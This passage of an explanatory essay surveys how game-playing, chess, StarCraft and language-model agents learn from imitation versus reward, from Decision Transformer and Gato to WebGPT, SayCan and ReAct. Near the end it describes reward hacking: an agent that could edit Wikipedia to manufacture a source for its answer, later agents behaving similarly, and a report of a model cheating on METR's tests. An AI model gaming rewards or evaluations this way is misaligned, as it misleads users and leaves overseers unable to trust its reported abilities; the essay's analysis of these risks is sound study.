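The fairest comparison is with behaviour cloning, which used the same network and data without the return token. Multi-Game Decision Transformer won on 31 of 41 games by the paper's count (its table of raw scores has it ahead on 35, sometimes by very little). Against CQL, the same table has it ahead on 33. The scores below are raw game points, so they are not comparable with the scaled Atari scores of the original Decision Transformer:

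| Game | Multi-Game Decision Transformer | Cloning | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 290.6 | 185.6 | 62.0 |
| Qbert | 13,734 | 11,276 | 11,700 |
| Seaquest | 5,174 | 1,176 | 643 |
| Boxing | 95.1 | 90.9 | 100.0 |
| Crazy Climber | 126,019 | 123,350 | 139,300 |

CQL used a convolutional network instead of a transformer, which may have hurt its performance. But return conditioning with the same type of convolutional network also beat CQL, so the architecture can't explain the whole difference. CQL also did not improve with larger networks, while Multi-Game Decision Transformer improved steadily from 10 million to 200 million parameters.

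Lee and colleagues also compared Multi-Game Decision Transformer with filtered cloning, a comparison missing from several later studies. They trained a 40-million-parameter clone on the top 10% of episodes in each game. The filter improved cloning, but Multi-Game Decision Transformer did better still when trained on all the episodes, and worse when trained on only the top 10%. Omori and colleagues found a near-tie between the two methods on simulated robots in 2025. On Atari, with screen images and a much larger network, the poor episodes apparently helped. Gato's strict filter may therefore have discarded useful experience, though without a return token Gato had no direct way to avoid imitating poor play in its training data.

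Results from Gato and from Lee and colleagues seem to conflict on transfer between Atari games. Pretraining did not improve Gato's performance on Boxing. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned their model on small amounts of data from five held-out games, and it did better than every other pretraining method they tried. However, the only agent they trained from scratch for this comparison used CQL. They did not compare their pretrained transformer with the same transformer started from random weights, as Gato's developers did on Boxing.

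Work on picking the target has continued, for example in *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025).

### The argument over scale and mimicry

Reed and colleagues claim in closing that scaling up and refining the same basic approach can produce a useful general-purpose agent. They trained networks with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters, and the larger ones scored clearly better after training on the same amount of data. Some enthusiasts concluded that building such an agent now required only more scale.

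In forum discussions that followed, sceptics answered that Gato transferred very little of what it learned from one task to another. It usually did worse than the specialists it had learned from, and its benefits on new tasks came mostly from data of the same kind. One commenter saw this as slight evidence for a future of many specialized AI services rather than one general system. Defenders of scaling replied that the first GPT models had also done worse than specialized programs, and that Gato was tiny compared with the language models of 2022. They thought it remarkable that one small network could learn hundreds of tasks without the training breaking down.

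Readers also disagreed about whether a network trained to copy experts could exceed them. Some argued that it never could, however large it became. Others pointed out that such a network can leave out a demonstrator's random mistakes or combine the strengths of several demonstrators, and that a Decision Transformer can be conditioned on a higher return than usual.

The first of these is consistent with the robot outperforming its expert. Combining strengths is harder because it requires stitching together parts of different trajectories. Gato can't be asked for a higher return because its sequences contain no returns. The sceptics described Gato's training correctly, but that training doesn't necessarily limit it to the expert's level.

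Commenters also disagreed about whether Gato had learned how its environments work. Some compared it unfavourably with agents that practise inside a learned simulation. Others thought that predicting one step after another would teach a network much the same thing. This argument fits Trajectory Transformer better than Gato, because Gato was not trained to predict observations. Gato may still have learned something about how a game responds, but only as far as this helped it predict the next action.

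### What became of the design

DeepMind applied Gato's approach to robot arms in 2023 with RoboCat, and researchers adopted the idea of writing actions as tokens in robot models built on language models. In games, the clearest successor is the agent in DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025), which plays commercial 3D games from the screen image alone, using a keyboard and mouse, and follows instructions in ordinary language.

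Gato learned text, images and control together from random weights. SIMA 2 starts from Gemini Flash-Lite, a language model that can already read images and text. The developers fine-tuned it to write its key presses and mouse movements as text in a fixed format, so it needs no special action tokens. They used three kinds of training:

- Most of the data are recordings of people playing. In some sessions one person gave instructions and another carried them out, so that the instruction really came before the action.
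- A smaller set adds reasoning and dialogue, which Gemini Pro wrote to match successful episodes.
- Online reinforcement learning follows. The agent attempts tasks with an automatic check, such as whether a certain message appears on the screen, and receives a reward for success.

The demonstrators are therefore people instead of trained agents, and reinforcement learning comes after imitation rather than before it. Reed and colleagues had said in 2022 that Gato could in principle be trained this way.

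SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and nearly as often as experienced players under the same time limits. Those limits were sometimes as short as three seconds, and people did better without them. In Minecraft, which was not among the training games, SIMA 2 succeeded at least once in 26 of 50 kinds of task, while SIMA 1 did so in two.

These results partly support both sides of the 2022 argument. Before training on gameplay, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of the tasks in the training environments and the stronger Gemini Pro at 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts. Large-scale training on text and images had not taught either model to play. After fine-tuning, though, SIMA 2 used its language training in a way that Gato never clearly did. It followed instructions in French and Chinese, although all the instructions in its gameplay training were in English, and it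 found the right building when told to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato.

Specialized training left SIMA 2 scoring 15% lower than the original Gemini model on a mathematics test and almost 20% lower on a science test. The paper calls such losses minor, which seems to understate them.

Pure imitation is still used. *SIMA 2* describes current agents of this type, including one from ByteDance, as generally trained on existing demonstrations. SIMA 2's developers want to move further away from imitation. In one experiment, they placed SIMA 2 in ASKA, a Viking survival game it had not trained on. One Gemini model proposed tasks, and another watched a video of each attempt and rated it from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. SIMA 2 then trained on its own rated attempts.

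This set-up lets the agent learn skills that nobody demonstrated. Selection for reward now happens through repeated training rather than in the data, and the reward is Gemini's rating of a video. The developers adjusted the rating instructions to make the ratings agree with human preferences on a small set of episodes, but training on the ratings will also reinforce any behaviour that Gemini wrongly rates as successful.

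## Chess transformers: whether imitators can exceed their demonstrators

After fine-tuning, Gato stacked blocks better than the agent that had supplied its demonstrations, though by an uncertain margin. Chess allows a cleaner test because players on sites such as Lichess have ratings. A player rated 1500 can expect to score about 95% against one rated 1000. If a model learns only from weak players' games, comparing its rating with theirs shows whether it has surpassed them.

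Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, ran this test with human games played on Lichess in 2023. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the text of the game records, one character at a time. Three models learned only from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. The text contained the moves and the result, but no ratings. The models never received the rules or a picture of the board, so they had to infer the legal moves from the records.

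Each model then played 300 games against weakened versions of Stockfish and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. The models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 (the paper elsewhere gives about 1450 for the first). The model with a cap of 1500 did not outperform its demonstrators. The success of the first two models also depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how a program chooses from the model's predictions.

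### A vote among the players

At a temperature of 1, the program picks moves at random with exactly the probabilities that the model gives them. (These models write a move in several characters, but whole moves are easier to follow.) At a temperature $\tau$ below 1, the program usually picks with the adjusted probabilities

$$p_\tau(a)=\frac{p(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/\tau}}$$

which favour the moves that were already likely. Close to zero, the program almost always takes the likeliest move. Zhang and colleagues used 0.001 for their best results.

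Suppose a position has seven legal moves, and each player chooses the best one 40% of the time and each of the other six 10% of the time. A model that has learned these probabilities perfectly plays the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, as the players do. At 0.5 it plays the best move 73% of the time, and at 0.25 about 98%. If it always takes the most likely move, it plays the best move every time, although each player it learned from misses that move 60% of the time.

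The effect can be stronger with several players whose mistakes differ. Suppose two players each choose the best move 45% of the time, and otherwise one plays a bad move, X, and the other plays a different bad move, Y. Each player's most frequent move is a bad one. But averaged over both players, the best move has a probability of 45% and each bad move has 27.5%, so the most likely move is the best one. Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the people in the data.

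They also prove that such a model cannot exceed its best demonstrator without lowering the temperature, provided that every demonstrator is equally likely to appear in every position. A perfect predictor $\hat f$ then reproduces the average of the $k$ demonstrators $f_i$, and its average reward $R$ is

$$R(\hat f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\;\le\;\max_i R(f_i)$$

An average cannot be larger than the largest number in it.

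The program selects the most common move without estimating reward. That move tends to be good because the players were trying to win and their mistakes were spread across different moves. An imitator can therefore outscore its demonstrators even if no one uses the data, the prompt or a search to select for high scores.

### When the vote fails

Sampling at a low temperature preserves a mistake when it is the most common move among the players. Suppose a pawn looks free but taking it loses the game. Half the players take it, 30% find the best move, and the rest choose something else. A model that has learned these frequencies finds the best move 30% of the time at a temperature of 1. At a temperature near zero it almost always takes the pawn, so it plays this position worse than the players it learned from.

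The vote also doesn't help if the recorded players all make the same move in a position, since the distribution then has only one candidate. Zhang and colleagues suspect that too little variety explains the failure at 1500. They measured how much players' moves varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times, and found less variation in the datasets with higher rating caps. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not play like a 2000 player who makes random mistakes.

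This explanation is plausible but unproven. The measurement covers mainly openings and endgames, since most middlegame positions occur only once in the data. Two of the models finished near 1500 and the third was no stronger, so the limit could also come from the network, which is small and is not given the board position. Training a larger network on the games capped at 1500 would help distinguish the two explanations.

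In real games the vote is much less reliable than in the example with seven moves. The model trained on players rated up to 1000 chose Stockfish's top move 22.6% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 29.6% of the time near zero. On average, the lower temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions where the model avoided a serious blunder, and a game has enough moves for such positions to matter.

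Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

### Combining what different people know

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the voting effect *skill denoising* and describe two other ways a model can exceed its demonstrators. In *skill selection*, the model follows whichever demonstrator is good at the problem at hand. In *skill generalization*, it combines the demonstrators' knowledge to solve a problem that none of them could solve.

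Skill selection does not require a low temperature. Suppose one chess player finds the right move 90% of the time in openings but only 30% of the time in endgames, and another has the opposite strengths. On a test with equal numbers of opening and endgame positions, each player scores 60%. If each player supplies 80% of the recorded moves in their stronger phase and the other player supplies the rest, a plain imitator is right $0.8\times 0.9+0.2\times 0.3=78\%$ of the time in both phases, which is better than either player's overall score. The earlier proof does not apply because the demonstrators no longer appear equally often in every position.

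For two demonstrators $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues derive a necessary condition:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(a)-r_x(b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big]>0$$

Here $r_x$ is the average reward on problem $x$, and $g$ is the probability that a recorded answer to $x$ came from that demonstrator. People have to contribute more on the problems they are better at. This is often roughly true. For example, lawyers write more about law than other people do, and chess players tend to play the openings they have studied.

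To test the three routes, Abreu and colleagues invented a large network of facts about fictional people and places, had simulated experts write about it, and trained a language model on the texts. In the denoising test, each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and made random errors about the rest. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. In the selection test, the model answered almost perfectly even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, as long as there were many experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

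Generalization was much harder. Each question joined two facts that no single expert knew together, such as a person's birthplace and the country that place is in. The model answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for simple statistical shortcuts. When it wrote out the intermediate fact first, it answered more than 60% correctly. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing out this fact turns the task back into skill selection, because some expert knows the answer to each step.

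After about move 15, nearly every position in a chess game is new, so a vote over the moves players made in that exact position would have nothing to count. Zhang's models must therefore generalize from similar positions to average out the players' mistakes. This is still a milder kind of generalization than discovering a strategy that none of the players knew, and the taxonomy doesn't cover such discoveries.

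### Copying a search engine's judgment

Google DeepMind trained a much stronger chess transformer on evaluations from the Stockfish engine rather than on human moves. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), first released as "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search", used only the positions from 10 million human games. For every legal move in each position, Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated the chance of winning. The resulting 15.3 billion labels would have taken a single processor about 24 years to compute.

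The 270-million-parameter transformer learned to predict these estimates. It divides the range from 0 to 100% into 128 equal bins and outputs a probability for each bin. To choose a move, the program runs the network on every legal move, computes each move's expected chance of winning, and plays the move with the highest. Supervised learning on Stockfish's output thus produced an agent that compares predicted rewards each time it acts, as a Q-learning agent does. It fits the definition of a reward maximizer more closely than Gato does, although both learned by imitation in a broad sense.

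The ratings below come from a tournament among chess programs. The puzzles require the whole sequence of correct moves.

| Program | Searches during play | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela Chess Zero, move network only | no | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | no | 2418 | 95.9% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
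| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move (the teacher) | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations per move | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

The transformer was rated 412 points below its teacher, Stockfish, which would be expected to score about 91% against it. Its well-known grandmaster-level rating of 2895 comes from fast games against people on Lichess. Against other programs there, it reached only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because people resign lost positions, because the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and because programs exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

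The agent also had some help from Stockfish. When several moves win, they can all fall in the top bin, and the agent may switch between winning plans without finishing the game. If its five best moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99% and Stockfish agreed, the agent played Stockfish's choice among them. So the claim that it plays without search has an exception in positions that were already won.

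*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by the developers of Leela Chess Zero, describes the method as distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer, which seems accurate. The network plays far better than the people whose games supplied the positions, but its demonstrator was Stockfish, which it did not surpass. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) also uses Stockfish as the teacher, and distinguishes this approach from training on move histories alone, which is what Zhang and colleagues did.

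Ruoss and colleagues also tried plain behaviour cloning of Stockfish's best moves, with a smaller, 9-million-parameter network. It solved 65.7% of puzzles, against 83.3% for the version that predicts the value of each move. Most of the gap appears to come from the amount of data, because Stockfish labels every legal move with a value but only one move per position as the best.

### Look-ahead inside the network

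A network that plays well without an outside search could rely on many rules of thumb, or it could work through future moves internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the move network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learns from games against itself, looks ahead in this way. The move network is trained to predict how often a tree search visits each move, so it imitates a search rather than human players.

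This transformer has one token for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can look for the squares where it stores information about a move. Jenner and colleagues selected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not. They counted each player's turn as one move, so the third move is Leela's second.

They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered position with a different solution, then copied the internal activations for one square from the altered run into the original run. If the network did not need the information on that square, its answer should barely have changed. Copying the square where the third move would land, in one of the later layers, reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, the average reduction for the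 most influential other square was only 0.55.

Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that often passes information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Setting just one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention weights to zero, in this head, could sharply reduce the probability the network gave the right move. A simple probe trained on the network's activations predicted the third move with 92% accuracy.

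The evidence is strong for these puzzles, but they were selected to make look-ahead likely. The evidence does not show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions, or whether Zhang's much weaker models do so at all. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela's network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines, but that its look-ahead behavior varies greatly with the position.

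A network trained only to predict can therefore learn part of the search that produced its training data. An observer who saw no search program running could wrongly conclude that the network was not planning.

### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, makes a more general argument in his April 2023 essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He argues that the task of predicting all the text on the internet does not have a ceiling at human intelligence, because predicting a text can demand more ability than writing it.

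One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The writer only has to choose two primes and multiply them. But a model that reads from left to right has to factor the product to predict the rest of the line, which is very hard for large numbers. Similarly, anyone can paste a game between two chess engines into a web page, but predicting the moves reliably takes roughly the strength of an engine.

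The argument about the task is sound, but it doesn't establish how much of the required ability a model will acquire. Training may never find a way to factor large numbers, and the model can still reduce its average error by improving on easier text. Some early replies to the essay accepted that the task is not limited to human-level ability, but objected that the title makes a claim about trained models while the argument is about their training task. Similarly, training a system with reward does not necessarily produce a system that pursues reward.

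Even when a model is able to play better than its demonstrators, low prediction error does not make it do so. A perfect predictor given the first 20 moves of a game between two players rated 1000 will continue with moves that such players would make, including their blunders. Knowing the best move might help it predict when a player will miss it, but it would still output the mistake. Zhang proved that, in his setting, a perfect predictor sampled at a temperature of 1 earns the average reward of its demonstrators.

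Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found a related failure inside Leela's move network. They passed the activations from intermediate layers directly to the output stage to see which move the network would choose if the remaining layers changed nothing. By the same selection criteria, the network solved 23,601 puzzles, but in another 8,648 an intermediate layer had the correct solution and the final output was a different move.

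The signs of look-ahead also appeared in the puzzles the network failed. Most of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice, which the network usually replaced with a quiet move. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to counter the later layers' bias toward safe play, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. In 97% of them, the network's value output rated the position after the correct move higher than the one after the move it chose.

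The move network thus does not simply choose the move that the value output would rate highest, although both share most of their layers. The search would have put almost all its weight on the correct moves, so the training target does not explain the errors. This differs from faithfully copying a weak player, because the network falls short of what it was trained to predict. But it shows that a network can find a good action internally and still not choose it.

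### Imitation and reward on the same StarCraft games

The chess experiments use different data and networks, so they cannot show how much an agent gains from reward beyond what imitation provides. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) made that comparison on StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game in which two players build armies and fight on a partly hidden map. All the agents learned only from 1.4 million recorded games by the top 22% of human players, and they had broadly the same network, which included a transformer.

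The cloning agent takes the recorded player's rating as an extra input. At run time, the developers set that input to the highest value, much as one would set a high target return for a Decision Transformer. Training only on the best players made cloning worse, because so few games remained. The agent beat a strong built-in opponent 84% of the time after training on all the games, but only 65% after training on players rated above 6000, and 51% after training on only those players' wins. Training on all the games and then fine-tuning on wins by top players raised the rate to 89%.

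The offline reinforcement learning agents start from cloning as well. They also learn a value function $V^\mu$, which predicts how the recorded players would do from each state. The *actor-critic* method then changes the probability of a recorded action in proportion to

$$\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\hat\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big(r_{t+1}+\gamma V^\mu(s_{t+1})-V^\mu(s_t)\Big)$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy, $\hat\mu$ is the clone and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If an action led to a state with better winning chances, it becomes more likely. The fraction corrects for the fact that the recorded players, not the new policy, chose the actions. Another agent keeps the cloned policy and uses the value function in a tree search during play.

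The final evaluation used a temperature of 0.8. The Elo ratings come from games among the agents, with the built-in opponent fixed at 1000:

| Agent | Elo | Wins against the built-in opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 1380 | 88% |
| Cloning, then fine-tuning on top games | 1485 | 95% |
| Offline actor-critic | 1548 | 98% |
| Offline actor-critic, with a correction for stability | 1563 | 97% |
| Cloned policy with tree search during play | 1578 | 95% |

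Fine-tuning closed about half the gap between plain cloning and the best agent, which used search. The remaining gap of 93 Elo points means that the searching agent would score about 63% against the fine-tuned one. Reward gave a moderate advantage over well-chosen imitation. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.8 helped every agent tested this way and raised plain cloning from 84% to 88%, as expected if some of the players' errors were random.

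Other uses of reward failed. Q-learning did not win a single game against the built-in opponent. A behavior-cloned agent conditioned on winning played no better than one without that condition, which Mathieu and colleagues attribute to unpredictable opponents and the method's inability to stitch together good parts of different games. A win is also a poor label for skill, since a professional who loses to another professional is still stronger than a beginner who beats another beginner.

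The successful agents departed from the recorded play only to a limited extent. When the actor-critic method updated its value function to match the new policy instead of keeping the recorded players' values, performance rose and then fell. Training repeatedly on the results of tree search also failed, probably because the search chose unfamiliar actions with inflated value estimates.

Mathieu and colleagues did not test these agents against people, so the ratings cannot show whether any of them exceeded the players in the data. The comparison did include the final version of AlphaStar from 2019, which learned first by imitation and then by playing. It had separate networks for the game's three factions and used several orders of magnitude more computing power. Its rating was 2968, almost 1,400 points above the best agent that had learned from recordings alone.

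## Agents built on pretrained language models

The chess and StarCraft models learned from recordings of the games they later played. A pretrained language model has learned to continue text on almost any subject, including cooking, shopping and programming. But that text contains few step-by-step records of people carrying out a particular task, and the model can only output text.

To turn it into an agent, a developer puts the model inside a program that runs a loop. The prompt states the goal and the permitted actions. The model continues the text by writing an action, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. In symbols,

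$$a_t\sim\pi(a\mid c_t),\qquad c_{t+1}=(c_t,\,a_t,\,o_{t+1})$$

where $c_t$ is all the text so far, $a_t$ is the action and $o_{t+1}$ is the result. A Decision Transformer runs in much the same way, except that its sequence also contains a return-to-go. Here the sequence has no reward in it, and the goal is just part of the text.

### A question in four steps

In ReAct, a system from 2022, the model can consult Wikipedia with three commands. *Search* returns the first five sentences of a page, *lookup* returns the next sentence on that page that contains a given phrase, and *finish* submits an answer. Before each command the model writes a short "thought", which stays in the text but has no effect outside it. Suppose the question is whether the Brooklyn Bridge or the Eiffel Tower opened first. An invented but typical run would be:

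| Step | Thought | Command | Result added to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need both opening dates. | search: Brooklyn Bridge | Five sentences, one of which gives 1883 |
| 2 | The bridge opened in 1883. Now the tower. | search: Eiffel Tower | Five sentences without an opening date |
| 3 | The date is missing, so I should look further down. | lookup: opened | A sentence that gives 1889 |
| 4 | 1883 is earlier than 1889. | finish: Brooklyn Bridge | The program stops |

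The third command depends on what the second failed to return. A model that wrote its whole answer at once would have had to recall the date or make one up.

### WebGPT: copied browsing and a learned judge

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), the first of three influential early systems, was modeled on how people browse the web. It gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only browser for answering questions, most of them from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. At each step, the model reads a summary that includes the question and the visible part of the current page, then writes a command, such as to run a search, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. The program saves the quoted passages, and at the end the model writes its answer from the question and these quotations. Each step starts from a new summary rather than a growing transcript, so the model retains from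 earlier steps only what the summary contains.

GPT-3 had not learned the format of the browser commands, so Nakano and colleagues recorded about 6,000 sessions in which people used the browser to answer questions. They then fine-tuned the pretrained model by behaviour cloning, training it to predict each person's next command.

They also showed people pairs of answers and asked which was better, which gave about 21,500 comparisons. From some 16,000 of these, a second network learned to give an answer a score $r$ such that

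$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

WebGPT's *reward model* is a network that scores answers as a learned stand-in for human judgment. If one answer scores a point higher than another, the model predicts that people will prefer it about 73% of the time. The best version of WebGPT runs the behavior-cloned agent 64 times on the same question and returns the answer with the highest score.

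People preferred these answers, each selected from 64 attempts, to the demonstrators' own in 56% of comparisons, and to the cloned agent's answers without selection in 68%. If preferences combine as the formula assumes, the cloned agent alone would have won only about 37% of comparisons with its demonstrators. So the cloned agent seems to have answered less well than the people it imitated, and selection slightly more than made up the difference.

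Nakano and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with the same reward model. It helped less than selection did: people preferred its answers to the clone's in 58% of comparisons, and combining it with selection added little benefit over selection alone. They suggested that one reason may be the unpredictability of the web, since an agent with 64 attempts can visit many more pages and judge afterwards which were useful. Reinforcement learning may also have exploited errors in the reward model more than selection did. They also found that carefully tuning the clone, including its sampling temperature, closed much of the gap they had first seen between cloning and reinforcement learning.

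In WebGPT, the network that writes the browsing commands learns by imitating example sessions, and the system uses a learned value to pick the answer with the highest predicted approval. That answer isn't necessarily accurate. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure rewards citing sources that the judges will find convincing, even when those sources do not fairly represent the evidence.

### SayCan: what would help and what would work

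A language model asked to help with a spilled drink may suggest using a vacuum cleaner, even if the robot that has to carry out the plan doesn't have one. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem by having the language model score a fixed list of the robot's skills instead of writing freely. Its system, SayCan, controls a one-armed wheeled robot in an office kitchen. Each skill has a short description, such as "find a sponge", and Google's language model PaLM computes how probable each description is as the next step of a plan for the user's request.

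A second network estimates whether the robot could carry out the skill from where it now stands. It learned this by temporal-difference learning, with a reward of 1 if the skill succeeded and 0 if it failed. With such a reward and no discounting, the expected return is the same thing as the probability of success. SayCan multiplies the two numbers,

$$\text{next skill}=\arg\max_{\ell}\;p(\ell\mid\text{request, steps so far})\;p(\text{success}\mid\text{state},\ell)$$

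and the robot performs the skill with the highest product. The program then adds that skill to the plan and repeats the calculation, until "done" has the highest score.

Suppose someone has spilled a drink and there is no sponge in view. With invented numbers, the choice might be:

| Skill | Language model's probability | Estimated chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
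| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

The product of the language model's score and the success estimate favours finding a sponge first. With the language model's score alone, the robot would try to pick up a sponge that isn't there, while with the success estimate alone it would drive to the table, because that is easy. Once the robot has a sponge in front of it, the success estimate for picking it up rises, which changes the result of the next calculation.

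Like a Q-learning agent, SayCan uses a value function trained by reinforcement learning and takes a maximum at every step. However, its values estimate only whether each skill will work, not whether it will help clean up the spill. A robot that maximized these values alone would choose whichever skill was easiest. The goal of cleaning up comes from the user's request and from what PaLM has learned about how people describe dealing with spills. SayCan also evaluates only one skill ahead.

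In a copy of the kitchen, human raters judged SayCan's plans correct for 84% of 101 requests, and the robot completed 74%. In the real kitchen, 81% of the plans were correct and the robot completed 60% of the requests. Without the success estimates, only 67% of the plans in the copy were correct. The difference was largest on 11 requests that tested whether the system took account of the robot's current situation, where planning success was 64% with the estimates and 18% without them. Overall, the estimates cut planning errors by about half, from 33% to 16%, a more modest improvement than the near doubling of performance that Ahn and colleagues attribute to grounding the language model in this way.

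Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of the errors to the language model. On long requests it often stopped too early, for example after bringing one of two objects, and it had trouble with negation, as in a request for a snack other than an apple. When they replaced PaLM with an older, smaller language model and kept the robot's skills the same, the share of correct plans fell from 84% to 70%. The robot planned better with a better language model, which helps explain why so many researchers moved to this approach.

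### ReAct: reasoning between the actions

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) involved no additional training in its main experiments, whereas SayCan needed a trained value function and WebGPT needed thousands of demonstrations. Yao, Zhao and colleagues wrote out a few solved examples with thoughts, commands and results, placed them before a new task, and had PaLM continue the text. The thoughts can break the goal into parts, track progress, or note that a search found nothing.

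Two of their tests allowed a comparison with trained agents. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated household, with tasks such as examining a piece of paper under a desk lamp. WebShop is the simulated online shop in which Agent Q later searched. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed.

| Agent | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 71 | 40.0 |
| Same prompts without thoughts | 45 | 30.1 |
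| Trained by imitation | 37 | 29.1 |
| Trained by imitation, then reinforcement learning | – | 28.7 |
| Human experts | – | 59.6 |

The imitation agent for ALFWorld was trained on about 100,000 expert trajectories for each type of task, while ReAct had two examples in its prompt. The ALFWorld figures are the best of several trials. Averaged over six sets of examples, ReAct completed 57% of the games, and the worst set reached 48%. In a footnote, Yao and colleagues mention another imitation agent, a fine-tuned GPT-2, that did much better than the one in the table after training on only 3,553 tasks. They left it out because it had trained on all types of task together. Since GPT-2 is itself a pretrained language model, ReAct's advantage over "trained agents" may be partly due to comparing it with agents that had never learned from general text.

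ReAct correctly answered 27.4% of questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia pages, slightly less than the 29.4% PaLM answered when reasoning from memory. Yao and colleagues examined a sample of the failures and found that made-up facts accounted for 56% of those without access to Wikipedia and none of ReAct's. ReAct made more reasoning errors, often repeating the same thoughts and commands. Text predictors are prone to this because text that has already repeated itself is likely to do so again.

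*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) also questions whether reasoning explains ReAct's success. It varied the prompts and found that interleaving thoughts with actions was not the source of the success. Performance in ALFWorld depended instead on a close similarity between the examples and the new task, and even replacing words with synonyms could hurt it. This makes ReAct look more like behaviour cloning with the demonstrations in the prompt, and less like planning.

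In ReAct, the prompt gives the model its goal, and the examples show how to work toward it. No part of ReAct estimates rewards or compares actions by their consequences, unless PaLM does so in its thoughts or internal computations. Because the examples show people solving tasks, they also steer the model toward success to some extent, as the demonstration at the start of Gato's sequence did.

Yao and colleagues also used filtered behaviour cloning to train models. They kept 3,000 of ReAct's own trajectories that had ended in a correct answer and fine-tuned smaller versions of PaLM on them. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters, then did better than a 62-billion-parameter version did with any of the prompts they tested.

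In 2023, developers ran the loop for much longer and with less supervision. AutoGPT, an open-source program, had GPT-4 divide a user's goal into subtasks, work on them and write new ones, though it often repeated steps without making progress. Voyager used GPT-4 to play Minecraft by writing small programs, and saved the ones that worked for later use. Neither changed the model's weights, so an agent could keep what it learned only in its text or its saved programs. However, OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 further on human ratings, so it was no longer purely a text predictor.

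### Training on the score

Prompts and human demonstrations can guide how a language model searches, but they don't check whether its searches lead to correct answers. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agents that search for information and write reports, describes reinforcement learning as a way to add this check. In one example, a language model rewrites a question as search queries and receives a reward only if the documents it finds enable another model to answer the question correctly. This training requires no demonstrations of good queries, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the queries look sensible.

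By 2025 and 2026, reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score had become a standard part of training leading agents, though their developers publish few details. The program may run tests on code or compare an answer with the correct one. The agent still runs in the same loop and writes one token at a time, but its weights now depend on which of its own past actions led to high scores, as well as on text that people wrote.

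Nakano and colleagues pointed out the risk in 2021. They wrote that if WebGPT could fill in web forms, it could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its answer. Even if no human demonstrator had done this, reinforcement learning would probably strengthen the behavior once the model tried it by chance. They considered the danger from WebGPT itself very low, since its browser could only send searches and follow existing links. Later agents have had far more freedom to act, and some have behaved much as this example suggests.

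### One model, three time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, summarizes a model's skill with software as a *time horizon*. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

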